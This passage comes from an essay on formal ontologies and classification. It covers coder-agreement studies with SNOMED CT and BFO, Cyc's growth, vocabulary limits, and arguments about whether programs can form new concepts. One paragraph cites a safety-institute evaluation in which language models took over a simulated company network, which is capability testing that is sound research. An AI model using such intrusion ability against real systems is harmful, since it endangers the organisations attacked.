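A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each receptionist had called only 50 people patients, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two coders. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement chance would produce. It can be used with any number of coders and when some answers are missing.

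Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models labelled 62,096 answers as "erasure" or "acknowledgment" and agreed on 97% of them, but kappa was only 0.60 because erasure was rare. The number of categories also affects raw agreement. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorted 88 software engineering papers and agreed on 86% with three categories and 66% with 22, but the kappas were much closer, at 0.68 and 0.62. Osborne, Neu and colleagues point out in *CUILESS2016* (2018) that chance agreement is close to zero in a clinical terminology with over 320,000 codes, so raw percentages can be used without correction.

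### Experts sort a holiday into classes

The best-known test of an upper ontology used Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), developed under Smith's leadership. In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*, Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018) asked eight people from BFO's list of contributors to classify 46 things to do with travel. Each came with a sentence, such as "I like drinking a beer with my pizza", and the experts picked a class from a list. BFO's classes exclude one another, so in principle each item has one right answer.

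On ten items, all eight experts agreed with each other and with the researchers. For example, they all classed drinking a beer as a process and a tourist as a role. Across the whole survey, though, only 51% of the experts on average chose the researchers' answer, and 69% chose the most popular answer. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. On nine items, no expert chose the researchers' answer.

One of the nine was "clubbing", in a sentence about many people dancing together. The researchers called it a process aggregate, because each dancer is doing something separate. Seven experts called it a single process, perhaps because everyone was in one place and dancing to the same music. Everyone seems to have understood the sentence, but they counted the dancing differently, much as Wittgenstein's carpenter and chemist would with the parts of a chair. BFO's realism requires there to be a correct count whatever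 the ontology is for, and Stevens and colleagues assumed there was one. But even people who had worked on BFO did not converge on the researchers' answer.

Other mismatches may have been the researchers' mistakes. They classed a holiday location as a spatial region, while six experts chose "site". One expert explained that BFO's regions belong to a fixed Newtonian space, so a place on the moving Earth keeps passing from one region to another. Stevens and colleagues accepted that they might have been wrong. The 69% figure is safer to rely on because it doesn't depend on the researchers' answers.

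Agreement on a class can also hide doubt about what a sentence means. All eight experts classed a tendency to get bitten by mosquitoes as a disposition, but one commented that the speaker might mean a history of bites instead.

Practice with a class seems to help only moderately. Stevens and colleagues counted how many ontologies in the OBO Foundry used each BFO class. This count had a correlation of 0.52 with the experts' agreement with the researchers, and of 0.37 to 0.44 with three measures of the experts' agreement with one another. These correlations are rough because most classes had just two test items. "Function" was the fourth most widely used class, but only 38% of the experts' answers matched the researchers' on the one item meant to test it.

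The survey was also harder than ordinary ontology work in some ways. The researchers deliberately wrote sentences that were not definitions, and the experts could not ask anyone what a sentence meant. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so tiredness may have lowered agreement on the last items, which concerned BFO's least familiar classes. But the experts were less confident on the items they disagreed about, so they tended to know when their answers were doubtful.

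### Coding with SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology with more than 300,000 codes for concepts such as diseases, procedures and body parts. Many codes have axioms in a description logic, so SNOMED CT counts as a formal ontology, but few have definitions in ordinary language. Coders can combine several codes when no single one fits.

Even professional coders often choose different codes. For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent 319 questions and answers from research forms on rare diseases to three companies that sell coding services. All three companies chose the same main concept in 33% of cases, and the two that agreed most often did so in 44%, according to Osborne and colleagues.

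Some of the variation comes from the software that coders search with. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, three physicians agreed fully in 44% of cases with one SNOMED CT browser and in 53% with another. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) describes that experiment and reports a similar problem in its own study, where the browser could not find the code for chronic intractable pain from the words "intractable pain" unless the coder typed an asterisk first.

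The study was part of ASSESS CT, a European project on whether SNOMED CT could serve as a common terminology for the EU. Two medically trained annotators coded 20 short texts containing 231 chunks, or phrases that each expressed one clinical idea. Two coding experts then reviewed the annotators' work and wrote a reference standard. The annotators' codes matched both each other and the reference standard for just 50 chunks, or 21.6%. For another 17 chunks, the annotators chose the same codes but the experts chose different ones, so the annotators agreed with each other on 29% of the chunks.

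Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into five groups. A chunk could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | An annotator took "MVT qd" to mean daily multivitamins, but it stood for three drugs |
| Gaps in the guidelines | 38 | No rule specified whether "blood pressure" is a finding or something to observe |
| The ontology | 22 | "Malignant lymphoma" has one code as a disease and another as an abnormality of tissue |
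| Similar search terms | 22 | "Anxious cognitions" leads to the code for Worried, which is separate from Anxiety |
| Language | 9 | "The artery" refers back to a particular artery that the text named only in part |

Carelessness, such as typing errors and ignored instructions, caused most of the disagreements. If that is right, the low agreement is weak evidence for Winograd and Flores's view of interpretation, since a typing error has little to do with the background of practice. But nobody asked the annotators why they chose their codes, so attributing these disagreements to carelessness is partly guesswork, and some may be real differences in interpretation. One clear difference in interpretation is among the disagreements attributed to problems with the ontology. A text mentioned "slight bleeding" near a heart valve, and one annotator took "slight" to describe the amount of blood while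 the other took it to describe the severity of the bleeding.

Formal axioms might have shown that some of the different codes were equivalent, but Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement that logical reasoning could resolve. For "former smoker", one annotator chose the code Ex-smoker and the other combined Smoker with In the past. These mean much the same thing, but a reasoning program could not infer this because no axiom connected Ex-smoker with time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's advice to treat a missing axiom as a bug seems right here, and an author could fix the problem by adding one, but no axiom could settle whether "slight" refers to the blood or the danger.

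Agreement is not unusually low with SNOMED CT. In *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (2019), Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues compared it with a collection of other terminologies. For English texts, agreement on the codes alone was the same with both (alpha 0.64), although the collection offered about seven times as many concepts. The researchers had expected annotators to agree more when they had fewer concepts to choose from, but found no clear sign of this across six languages. They suggested that written definitions might help, but did not test this.

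### Different codes for the same reading

Two coders can understand a text in the same way and still choose different codes. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines many medical vocabularies, has separate codes for "antidementia drug" and "antidementia agents". If one coder picks the first and the other picks the second, anyone counting exact matches will record a disagreement.

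In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2023), two rheumatologists gave diagnoses from hospital letters the same SNOMED CT codes in 73% of cases. Their codes matched for 82% of the diagnoses that contained a single finding, but for only 8% of those that contained several. A panel of clinicians then judged whether the codes captured what the letter's author meant, and rated 98% of them good or acceptable.

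This is the strongest evidence that low agreement exaggerates differences of interpretation. It probably understates those differences somewhat, because the two coders sat on the panel that judged their work. Del-Pinto and colleagues also note that whether a code is acceptable depends on its purpose. A broad code for arthritis is good enough for counting everyone with arthritis but useless for finding people with one subtype.

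A method that takes less work is to give partial credit for codes that are close together in the hierarchy. When Osborne and colleagues had two annotators code 1,929 mentions of disorders that earlier annotators had been unable to match to one code, exact agreement was 52%. Counting the broader classes that the chosen codes shared raised agreement to 78%. But distance in a hierarchy is a poor measure of difference in meaning. One annotator coded "redness" as Redness and the other as Erythema, the medical word for it, and the pair scored 0.22 out of 1. Del-Pinto and colleagues found the opposite problem with "mild colitis". One coder chose Disorder of colon, a single step from the right code, and the panel rejected it as far too vague.

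### Rules, suggestions and rulings

Agreement between coders can improve considerably when they discuss their differences and add rules. Vikström, Skånér and colleagues (2007), in *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, matched 972 categories from a disease classification to SNOMED CT. Two coders worked separately on three random batches. They discussed their differences and wrote more rules after each of the first two batches, and their agreement rose from 69% on the first batch to 83% on the third.

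The remaining disagreements came mainly from categories with unclear meanings and from codes that were nearly the same. SNOMED CT had separate concepts for congenital anomalies of the digestive system, the digestive tract and the digestive organs, where the disease classification had only one category. Agreement was 23% in a chapter on reasons for contacting health services, which included a category for people who come to have test results explained. The coders could not tell whether that category covered only patients, a question similar to the receptionist's about the man who phoned for his father's results. Because the same two people wrote and applied the rules, some of the improvement may have come from getting to know each other's habits. Having a newcomer apply the rules would have been a better test of the rules themselves.

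In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) had six final-year medical students code items from medical forms with UMLS. Three coded the entry criteria for clinical trials, which were in free text, and three coded structured hospital forms. The students then had an hour's training and began using a program that suggested codes from more than 300,000 items that experts had already coded. Agreement between coders (alpha) rose from 0.19 to 0.43 for the entry criteria and from 0.50 to 0.62 for the structured forms.

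Most of the improvement seems to have come from the students using single codes more often. All three used a single code for 14% of the entry criteria before the training and 45% afterwards. For instance, once they had a single suggested code for informed consent, they no longer had to combine several codes to express it. On the criteria where at least one student used several codes, alpha rose only from 0.12 to 0.16.

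The study had no control group, the students coded different forms before and after, and Varghese and colleagues did not separate the effect of the training from that of the suggestions. The effect is still plausible, since Bollen and Halpin's volunteers also used more of the same tags when they saw suggestions. In both cases, people may agree because they follow the same precedent, even if they interpret the text differently. Such agreement is enough for a hospital that wants to find all its records on informed consent, but it doesn't show that the coders would agree about a case without a precedent.

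More recent studies of other kinds of text show that measured agreement depends heavily on the procedure. For *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), two trained people classified teachers' requests to an AI system and the system's responses. Their kappa was 0.59 for requests and 0.30 for responses when they worked independently, but 0.81 and 0.83 in a later verification round. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) classified how language models behave when users push them. Alpha among its three human coders rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after someone ruled on their disagreements, but according to the paper, the higher figure largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were. A published reliability of 0.8 can therefore mean that people applied a category in the same way or that they accepted one person's rulings.

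### Language models as coders

A language model doesn't tire, so we can use one to see how much disagreement remains without fatigue. Its agreement with people can be as high as their agreement with one another. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* reports a kappa between 0.64 and 0.80 for the 22 categories when comparing a model with each of two people, and 0.62 when comparing the two people with each other.

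Models also tend to disagree with each other about the same things people do. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) classified the reasons readers gave for their judgements of literary style. Agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a reason concerned formal constraints, but only 0.48 on whether it concerned voice and naturalness. Human coders' agreement on voice and naturalness was 0.34. The researchers chose models from different families because models with similar designs might agree due to a shared bias.

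*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) has more direct evidence. Subject-matter experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that several language models labeled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. The drop more likely comes from the texts or the categories than from carelessness, because experts have no reason to be more careless on the texts where the models disagreed. It could be either, since a vague text and a vague category would produce the same pattern.

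The main result on the other side is from *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), which found that models agreed with each other less than people did on all six ritual features where it compared them. But the models included Llama 3.2, which marked nearly every feature as present, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The models still did best on features that people agreed about, such as whether participants sang in unison.

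### Telling the causes apart

Most of these studies record only which codes people chose, so the researchers have to infer why the codes differ. One improvement is to score agreement twice, as *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems* did for three physicians who coded eye cases. The first score required identical codes, while the second required only that an independent reviewer thought the codes meant the same thing. The difference between the two scores estimates how much disagreement comes from redundant codes.

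To tell the other causes apart, researchers would need to know how each coder understood the text before choosing a code. Each coder could first write a sentence saying in ordinary language what the passage means and answer a practical question, such as whether the person needs treatment today. Researchers could then randomly assign coders to different working conditions and have them code some passages again a month later.

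| Possible cause | Change or comparison | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor definitions | Give half the coders written definitions | Their codes match more often |
| Redundant codes | Have a reviewer who doesn't know the coders merge equivalent codes | Agreement rises after the merger |
| Weak tools | Give half the coders a better browser | Their codes match more often |
| Ambiguous text | Give half the coders the whole record instead of a snippet | Their sentences and their codes both converge |
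| Carelessness | Compare each coder's first and second attempts | Coders contradict themselves |
| Different readings | Compare the sentences and practical answers of coders who have the whole record | Coders repeat their own answers but still differ from each other |

Even with good definitions and a good browser, coders might also describe a case in equivalent sentences but choose codes that are not equivalent. They would then agree about the case but disagree about what the category covers, as the billing office and the front desk do about Dan.

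The passages should include unusual cases as well as routine ones, as in the proposed test with receptionists. Vikström's rules and Varghese's suggestions both helped coders with material similar to what they had already seen, so neither study shows whether such help would extend to cases nobody foresaw.

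## Can a finite vocabulary keep up with new distinctions?

Coders can record a difference between two cases only if the vocabulary can express it. Suppose Ana stitches a cut on Ben's hand, and Ben has agreed to it. Now suppose she does the same thing while he is telling her to stop. A court would treat these situations very differently, but the clinic's ontology can describe only who is a patient, who is a clinician and who treats whom. All 15 atomic facts are the same in both situations, so both correspond to the same formal interpretation. Since the truth of a sentence depends only on the interpretation, every sentence that is true of one situation is also true of the other. So no axiom written in this vocabulary can allow treatment with consent and forbid treatment without it.

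The same limit applies to any vocabulary, and to any logic in which the interpretation of the names determines which sentences are true. Adding axioms or using a faster computer doesn't remove the limit.

### Compound terms and new names

A finite vocabulary can be used to express endlessly many distinctions. Cyc has functions that build terms out of other terms, so its builders can write LiquidForm(nitrogen), one of Lenat's examples, without creating a separate name for liquid nitrogen. Some functions can apply to their own results. From MotherOf and Ana, a program can form MotherOf(Ana), MotherOf(MotherOf(Ana)) and so on, with a term for every generation. Lenat therefore thought that the exact number of basic terms in Cyc was unimportant.

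A finite vocabulary can produce endless compound terms and still miss some distinctions, just as the endless series of even numbers leaves out the odd ones. The meaning of a compound term depends on the meanings of its parts, so if the parts apply to the same things in two situations, the compound does too. "Clinicians who treat someone who treats no one" is a new description built from "clinician" and "treats", but it doesn't distinguish treatment with consent from treatment without it.

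Recording that difference requires a new name, such as the relation "treats with consent". Logicians call an addition to an ontology a conservative extension if it leads to no new conclusions that use only the old names. They call the new name definable if an expression in the old vocabulary could replace it everywhere. The table compares three additions to the clinic's original ontology, which allowed 51 situations.

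| Addition | Definable? | Conservative? | Old situations still possible | Situations in the new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Busy clinician", defined as a clinician who treats at least two people | Yes | Yes | 51 | 51 |
| "Treats with consent", with the axiom that anyone who treats with consent treats | No | Yes | 51 | 87 |
| "Pharmacist", with the axioms that every pharmacist is a clinician and that Carla is a pharmacist | No | No | 20 | 33 |

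"Busy clinician" is only an abbreviation. "Treats with consent" leaves all the old situations possible but splits some of them, so a situation with one treatment becomes two and a situation with two treatments becomes four. The pharmacist axioms rule out 31 of the old situations because they imply that Carla is a clinician, which is a new conclusion in the old vocabulary.

The example of Ben's hand also proves that "treats with consent" cannot be defined in the old vocabulary. Any such definition would give the same answer in two situations with the same old facts, but here the answers differ. The logician Alessandro Padoa described this test in 1900. In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that the test detects every undefinable term in first-order logic. If no two models agree on the old names and differ on the new one, then a definition exists.

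Conservative extensions let people add distinctions without changing the conclusions that others draw from the old terms. But checking that an extension is conservative can take a long time. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter showed in *Did I Damage My Ontology?* (2006) that for a basic description logic, the time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the ontology in the worst case, whereas ordinary reasoning in the same logic takes at most exponential time. Ontologists also have to notice that they need a new distinction and agree on a term for it.

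### Forty years of adding terms to Cyc

Cyc is the longest-running test of whether people can add terms fast enough. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) describes the original plan as a ten-year project to encode 400 encyclopedia articles and the background knowledge needed to read them. Once Cyc knew enough, it was supposed to learn by reading and conversation, and later by making its own discoveries. In 1985 the team also expected to need fewer new terms over time. After the first few thousand articles, ten more would require only about one new term.

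Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc's builders took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because barns don't have heads. A builder would write this down in logic, adding terms if necessary, and then try to generalize it, for example from horses to animals. Software suggested broader classes and flagged conflicts with what Cyc already contained.

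| Year | Version | Terms | Assertions | Person-years so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Cyc | About 100,000 | About 1 million | 100 |
| 2012 | OpenCyc 4.0, a public version | 239,000 | 2.0 million | – |
| 2016 | ResearchCyc, a version for researchers | 500,000 | 5 million | – |
| 2023 | Cyc | – | About 30 million | 2,000 |

Cyc's vocabulary did not level off as its team had hoped. Cyc had about ten assertions per term in 1995, and ResearchCyc had the same ratio in 2016, so new knowledge seems to have kept requiring new terms. The comparison is rough because the released versions contained only part of Cyc. Many of the new terms may also have been names of particular places or products, which would be little evidence that Cyc needed new general distinctions.

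Cyc's predicted shift to learning by reading did not happen either. Around 1990, Lenat was aiming for roughly 100 million axioms. In 1995 he thought that a million handwritten axioms would be enough for Cyc to start gathering more from text in the mid-1990s. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that Cyc eventually had about 30 million assertions, and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never happened. The pace of the work supports this conclusion. The team wrote about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995, and by Liu's figures the average afterwards was about 15,000. If Cyc had been learning by itself, the number should have risen much more. In 2023 people were still checking each axiom by hand.

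Liu estimates that the project cost $200 million in total. Cycorp, which took it over in the mid-1990s, says that $100 million went into the first decade, but by another estimate the project had cost only $60 million by 2002.

Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quotes Lenat on "the doneness of Cyc". He thought that mostly specialist knowledge remained to be added, in areas such as finance and oncology. A company called Lucid was selling the system. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could ask in English for patients who had developed a bacterial infection after a certain heart operation, and Cyc would find candidates for a study and explain why it had chosen them. In work for the financial industry, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people knew each other, because an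 organizational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other.

That inference depends on the sort of fact nobody would enter into a financial database, so Cyc's general knowledge was useful. But Lucid's staff still had to interview experts and read documents for each new customer. Lenat later said that the Cleveland Clinic project had required about 120,000 new assertions, although 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already in its knowledge base. If this is right, the existing vocabulary covered most of the reasoning, but one hospital's questions about heart patients still took a lot of extra work.

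### Why Cyc did not take off

According to Davis, the AI community regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and people who needed real-world knowledge usually turned to other sources, such as Wikipedia. Many researchers blame Cyc's approach, which was to write common sense out by hand. The success of language models is strong evidence that this wasn't necessary, but weaker evidence that it is impossible.

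Cyc stalled on translating English into its own formal language. Lenat had expected its growing knowledge to make this easier. But translating a sentence requires deciding which existing term fits, or that none does, and Dreyfus had doubted that a list of facts could supply that kind of judgement.

Cyc never reached a third of the 100 million axioms Lenat had once wanted, so a defender of the approach could argue that it was too small. That argument is hard to reconcile with Lenat's later view that a million would be enough to begin. Hiring more people might not have helped. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work became less coherent. Neuhaus and Hastings would expect this, since everyone who adds terms to a shared vocabulary has to agree with the others about what the terms mean.

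Choosing between these explanations is hard because Cycorp published so little. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that no systematic evaluation of Cyc had been published. Davis thought that evaluating it would be difficult even with Cycorp's help. Nearly all of its handwritten assertions are presumably true, so an evaluator would have to measure how much common sense is missing, and nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of common sense. Davis also suspected that Cyc's builders might have used some symbols inconsistently. Two assertions could then each be true as their writers meant them but wrong when combined, and finding such errors would take very careful analysis.

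Davis inferred that Cyc's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid for it for thirty years. But their satisfaction may have come mostly from specialist rules that experts supplied for each project, and only a little from common sense.

The published record contains no example of a distinction that Cyc's builders could not add a term for. They even changed the formal language when they had to. Their original format was awkward for facts that relate three things, such as that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, so they moved to a richer logic. They later added contexts as well. Cyc's record therefore counts mainly against the prediction that a large enough vocabulary would start to extend itself.

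### Uses that nobody can list

Some critics argue that no computer program could extend its own vocabulary in the way people do. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from the uses of everyday objects. Someone can use a screwdriver to open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and its corners can crack coconuts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

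1. The uses of an object depend on the goals, abilities and surroundings of whoever has it, and all of these keep changing.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Someone who knows that an engine block makes a good paperweight can't infer from this that it will crack a coconut.
3. Nobody can therefore list all the uses of an object in advance.
4. An algorithm needs an ontology that its designers have provided, explicitly or implicitly, and can only recombine what is in it.
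5. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a truly new use, whereas living things do so all the time.

Roli and colleagues conclude that general intelligence is impossible for any system equivalent to an ordinary computer, including a robot.

The first three steps are persuasive and give good reason not to build an ontology around a fixed list of purposes. But a program can infer uses from properties without a list of uses. Roli and colleagues accept that it could infer how to crack a coconut if it had a rule about hitting breakable things and the facts that coconuts are breakable and engine blocks have hard, sharp corners. They reply that nobody can list all the relevant properties either. They compare a program's world to LEGO bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways that depend on how the bricks are made. With sticky tape and a cutter, there is no longer a fixed set of pieces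 or of ways to join them.

The weak point in Roli and colleagues' argument is the step from saying that nobody can list all the uses of objects in advance to saying that no algorithm can produce them. A program can generate whole numbers forever without a list of them. To exclude algorithms, Roli and colleagues would need to prove that the uses of objects are uncomputable, as Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but they don't give such a proof. They also accept that people can always extend a formal model to include a new behaviour. They claim that this process never ends, but a program could still carry out many of the steps.

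Roli and colleagues also argued that the ontology of a machine learning program is implicit in its training data and in the measure of success its designers chose. In their view, such a program has no goals of its own, and its actions do not arise from the history of its internal organization. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that a language model has plenty of such history, in the weights it acquired in training and in the text of the current conversation.

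This reply answers the point about history but not the one about goals. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, later argued that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, which algorithms do not do. That difference may matter a great deal for whether a machine can want anything, but it matters less for vocabulary, because a new use that a program found for an engine block would still be new even if someone else had set the goal.

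Recent results also count against the argument. Roli and colleagues used mathematics as an example of discovery that no algorithm fully captures. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, on stumbling around in a dark room until he found the light switch, and concluded that the insight "is not algorithmic". In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

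Roli and colleagues could reply that the construction is a combination of existing mathematical concepts, since mathematicians can define it in terms they already had. But the same is true of Wiles's proof. If combining old concepts can produce work of this quality, being restricted to such combinations is much less of a limitation than they suggested.

People who break into computer systems use software features in ways the designers never intended. The UK AI Security Institute found in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two language models could take over a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both models did original security research in the process. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but neither fact explains how they found uses for the software that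 nobody had listed for them.

A simulated network is also a digital environment, and Roli and colleagues hold that everything in such an environment is predefined. They could therefore classify any success by a program as already implicit in its starting ontology. Step 4 would then be true whatever programs did, so it would not help anyone predict what programs will fail to do.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

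Barry Smith, who led the development of Basic Formal Ontology, is also a prominent sceptic about general AI. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), he and Jobst Landgrebe argue that engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence only if they had an adequate mathematical model of the human mind and brain. They think no such model is possible because the mind and brain form a complex system.

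In a complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith define it, new kinds of elements can appear, the way elements interact depends on which elements they are, and the same event can have different effects in different contexts. The system also never settles into a stable pattern, so even a very long record of its past is not a representative sample of its future. In a conversation, for example, one remark can change the subject, the mood or what the speakers want from each other, and training a program on old conversations does not enable it to predict which of these will happen next. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can do very well in simpler systems, and in narrow tasks where an approximate model is good enough.

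Critics can accept all of this about complex systems and still reject the claim that engineers need to model the mind. Aeroplanes fly, although nobody designed them from an adequate model of a bird. Likewise, a program doesn't have to predict a conversation to take part in it. People can't predict their conversations, but they take part by responding to each remark as it comes.

Landgrebe and Smith argued in a 2019 paper that computers cannot pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could insist on a longer test, but language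 models now also handle long conversations on almost any subject, so the difficulty of modelling complex systems has limited them much less than Landgrebe and Smith expected.

Believing this is consistent with promoting fixed categories, because classifying something does not require predicting what it will do. A meteorologist can tell a hurricane from a tornado without knowing where either will go. But if complex systems keep producing new kinds of things, ontologies of medicine or law will keep needing new classes. Smith says people should revise these ontologies as science advances. Basic Formal Ontology is general enough that a new disease would probably fit under one of its existing categories, but someone would still have to recognise the disease as new.

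### Programs that change their own vocabulary

Before he began Cyc, Lenat wrote a program that formed new concepts. The Automated Mathematician, or AM, which he described in 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It created new concepts by altering and combining the definitions of old ones, and selected which were worth exploring. It arrived at the prime numbers this way, although Lenat had to recognise and name them. After a while, AM stopped producing anything interesting. Lenat took this as evidence that such a program needs far more knowledge to start with, and this became a main reason he built Cyc.

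AM fits Winograd and Flores's complaint that programs form concepts only by combining the ones they already have, and so does much of the work on predicate invention in logic-based machine learning. Suppose a program has records of people's mothers and fathers and has to learn from examples what a grandparent is. With only those two relations, it needs four rules: a grandparent is a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother or a father's father. If it invents a relation that covers both mothers and fathers, it needs only one rule, that a grandparent is a parent's parent.

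Muggleton and Buntine's 1988 program CIGOL invented relations of this sort and prompted its human teacher to name them. The invented relation "parent" is definable, so it does not let the program distinguish situations it could not already tell apart. But it makes the rules shorter and easier to learn, and may help a program find a pattern it would otherwise have missed.

Other programs go beyond definitions and invent hidden properties. Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Theory Learning as Stochastic Search in the Language of Thought*, gave a program data on which objects in a set interact. The program could explain the data by positing two hidden classes, which people would call magnets and magnetic objects. Magnets interact with both classes, while magnetic objects interact only with magnets. The program's input included neither the classes nor which objects belonged to them. Once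 the program has placed an object in a class, it can also predict how that object will behave with others it has not been paired with.

Alan Bundy and his colleagues at the University of Edinburgh have worked on programs that repair a vocabulary after it has failed. Their system GALILEO looks for conflicts between physical theories and observations. When the two give different values for the same quantity, one of its strategies, "Where's my stuff?", splits the quantity into a visible part and an invisible part. For example, stars in spiral galaxies orbit faster than they would if the galaxy contained only the matter astronomers can see. Applying the strategy here adds a term for the unseen matter, as astronomers did with dark matter. This distinction is new because the old vocabulary had no way to separate the two kinds of matter.

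A later system from the same group, ABC, works on logical theories more generally. If a theory implies something false, the system examines the proof and tries to break one of the proof's steps. It can remove or change an axiom, but it can also split one name into two or give a relation an extra argument.

In the sick doctor example, a repair program could remove the contradiction by giving Patient and Clinician an extra place, so that Ana is a patient in relation to one thing and a clinician in relation to another. A person would recognise the extra place as the episode of care, but nothing in the program would identify it as such. The program could also repair the ontology in many other ways, for example by using one name for patients in axiom 1 and another in axiom 2. Someone would still have to choose a repair that makes sense for the clinic and explain the new term to the people who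 enter the records.

Repair programs also need a sign that something is wrong. In the sick doctor case the sign was a contradiction, and in the galaxies case it was a failed prediction. When Ana stitches Ben's hand without his consent, the receptionist can tell something is wrong because she hears Ben shouting, but the clinic's records remain consistent and every conclusion the program draws from them is true. The program has no basis for dividing "treats" into two relations unless consent affects something it can observe, such as whether patients return for their next appointment.

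## What happens when language models work with and without an ontology?

A language model could handle Ben's objection without a relation for consent. If a nurse's note mentions that he told Ana to stop, the model can take this into account when someone asks whether the treatment went well. It learned how people use words by training on a vast amount of text, without being given a list of permitted classes and relations. Researchers can therefore use language models to test what a program can do without an ontology, then add one and measure the difference.

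### The categories in a language model's answers

Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, looked for the upper ontology implicit in ChatGPT 3.5's answers. When they asked for it directly, ChatGPT listed general categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily the ones it used elsewhere. They therefore asked indirect questions, such as how a monkey differs from a hammer. ChatGPT answered that one is a living organism and the other an inanimate object, and they followed up by asking, for example, whether shadows are inanimate objects. They kept only the categories that ChatGPT used consistently in different contexts.

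Their experience is a reason to be cautious about *Ontologies in Design* (2025), in which researchers asked four chatbots from the same period what an ontology is. None of the chatbots' definitions allowed for more than one ontology, but the definitions may only reflect what is in textbooks.

ChatGPT used a core set of categories consistently. It treated everything as an entity and divided entities mainly into concrete and abstract ones. Like BFO, but unlike the two British standards that Rovai studied, it distinguished a person from that person's life. However, BFO has no class for abstract entities, and ChatGPT classified processes as abstract but the actions that make them up as concrete. Köhler and Neuhaus concluded that ChatGPT's categories differ too much from BFO's for a simple mapping.

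Outside this core, ChatGPT contradicted itself. When asked whether anything is both physical and abstract, it gave national flags as an example. When asked in the same session whether a flag is physical or abstract, it said that a flag is physical and not abstract. In separate conversations, it gave opposite answers about whether a shadow is a concrete entity. It also treated a coin as both concrete and abstract, whereas an ontologist would separate the coin from the value it represents.

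Köhler and Neuhaus thought that this flexible use of words helps a language model write but makes it a poor source of ontologies. The coin example shows why both are true. People also use one word for both the metal and the money, and this rarely confuses anyone. The BFO survey showed that experts don't classify things with perfect consistency either.

ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so its particular contradictions are mainly of historical interest. A later study, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), compared how people and more than 40 language models group 1,049 items. The models' groups matched people's better than chance, but most models had a correlation below 0.2 with people's judgements of how typical each item is of its category. Most people would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. A language model can therefore sort ordinary cases much as people do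 without sharing their sense of which cases are marginal, and marginal cases cause most of the trouble at the clinic's front desk. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar difference with abstract concepts. Language models relied more than people do on associations between words, and larger models did not seem any closer to people.

Clearer categories can make language models label text much more consistently. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) had several models label steps of reasoning with the values expressed, such as preventing harm. With an existing list of categories, different models chose the same label less than half the time. After the researchers revised the list, agreement averaged over 83%, about as high as when one model labelled the same text twice. The researchers kept revising the list until the models agreed, so this doesn't show that people would use the labels the same way.

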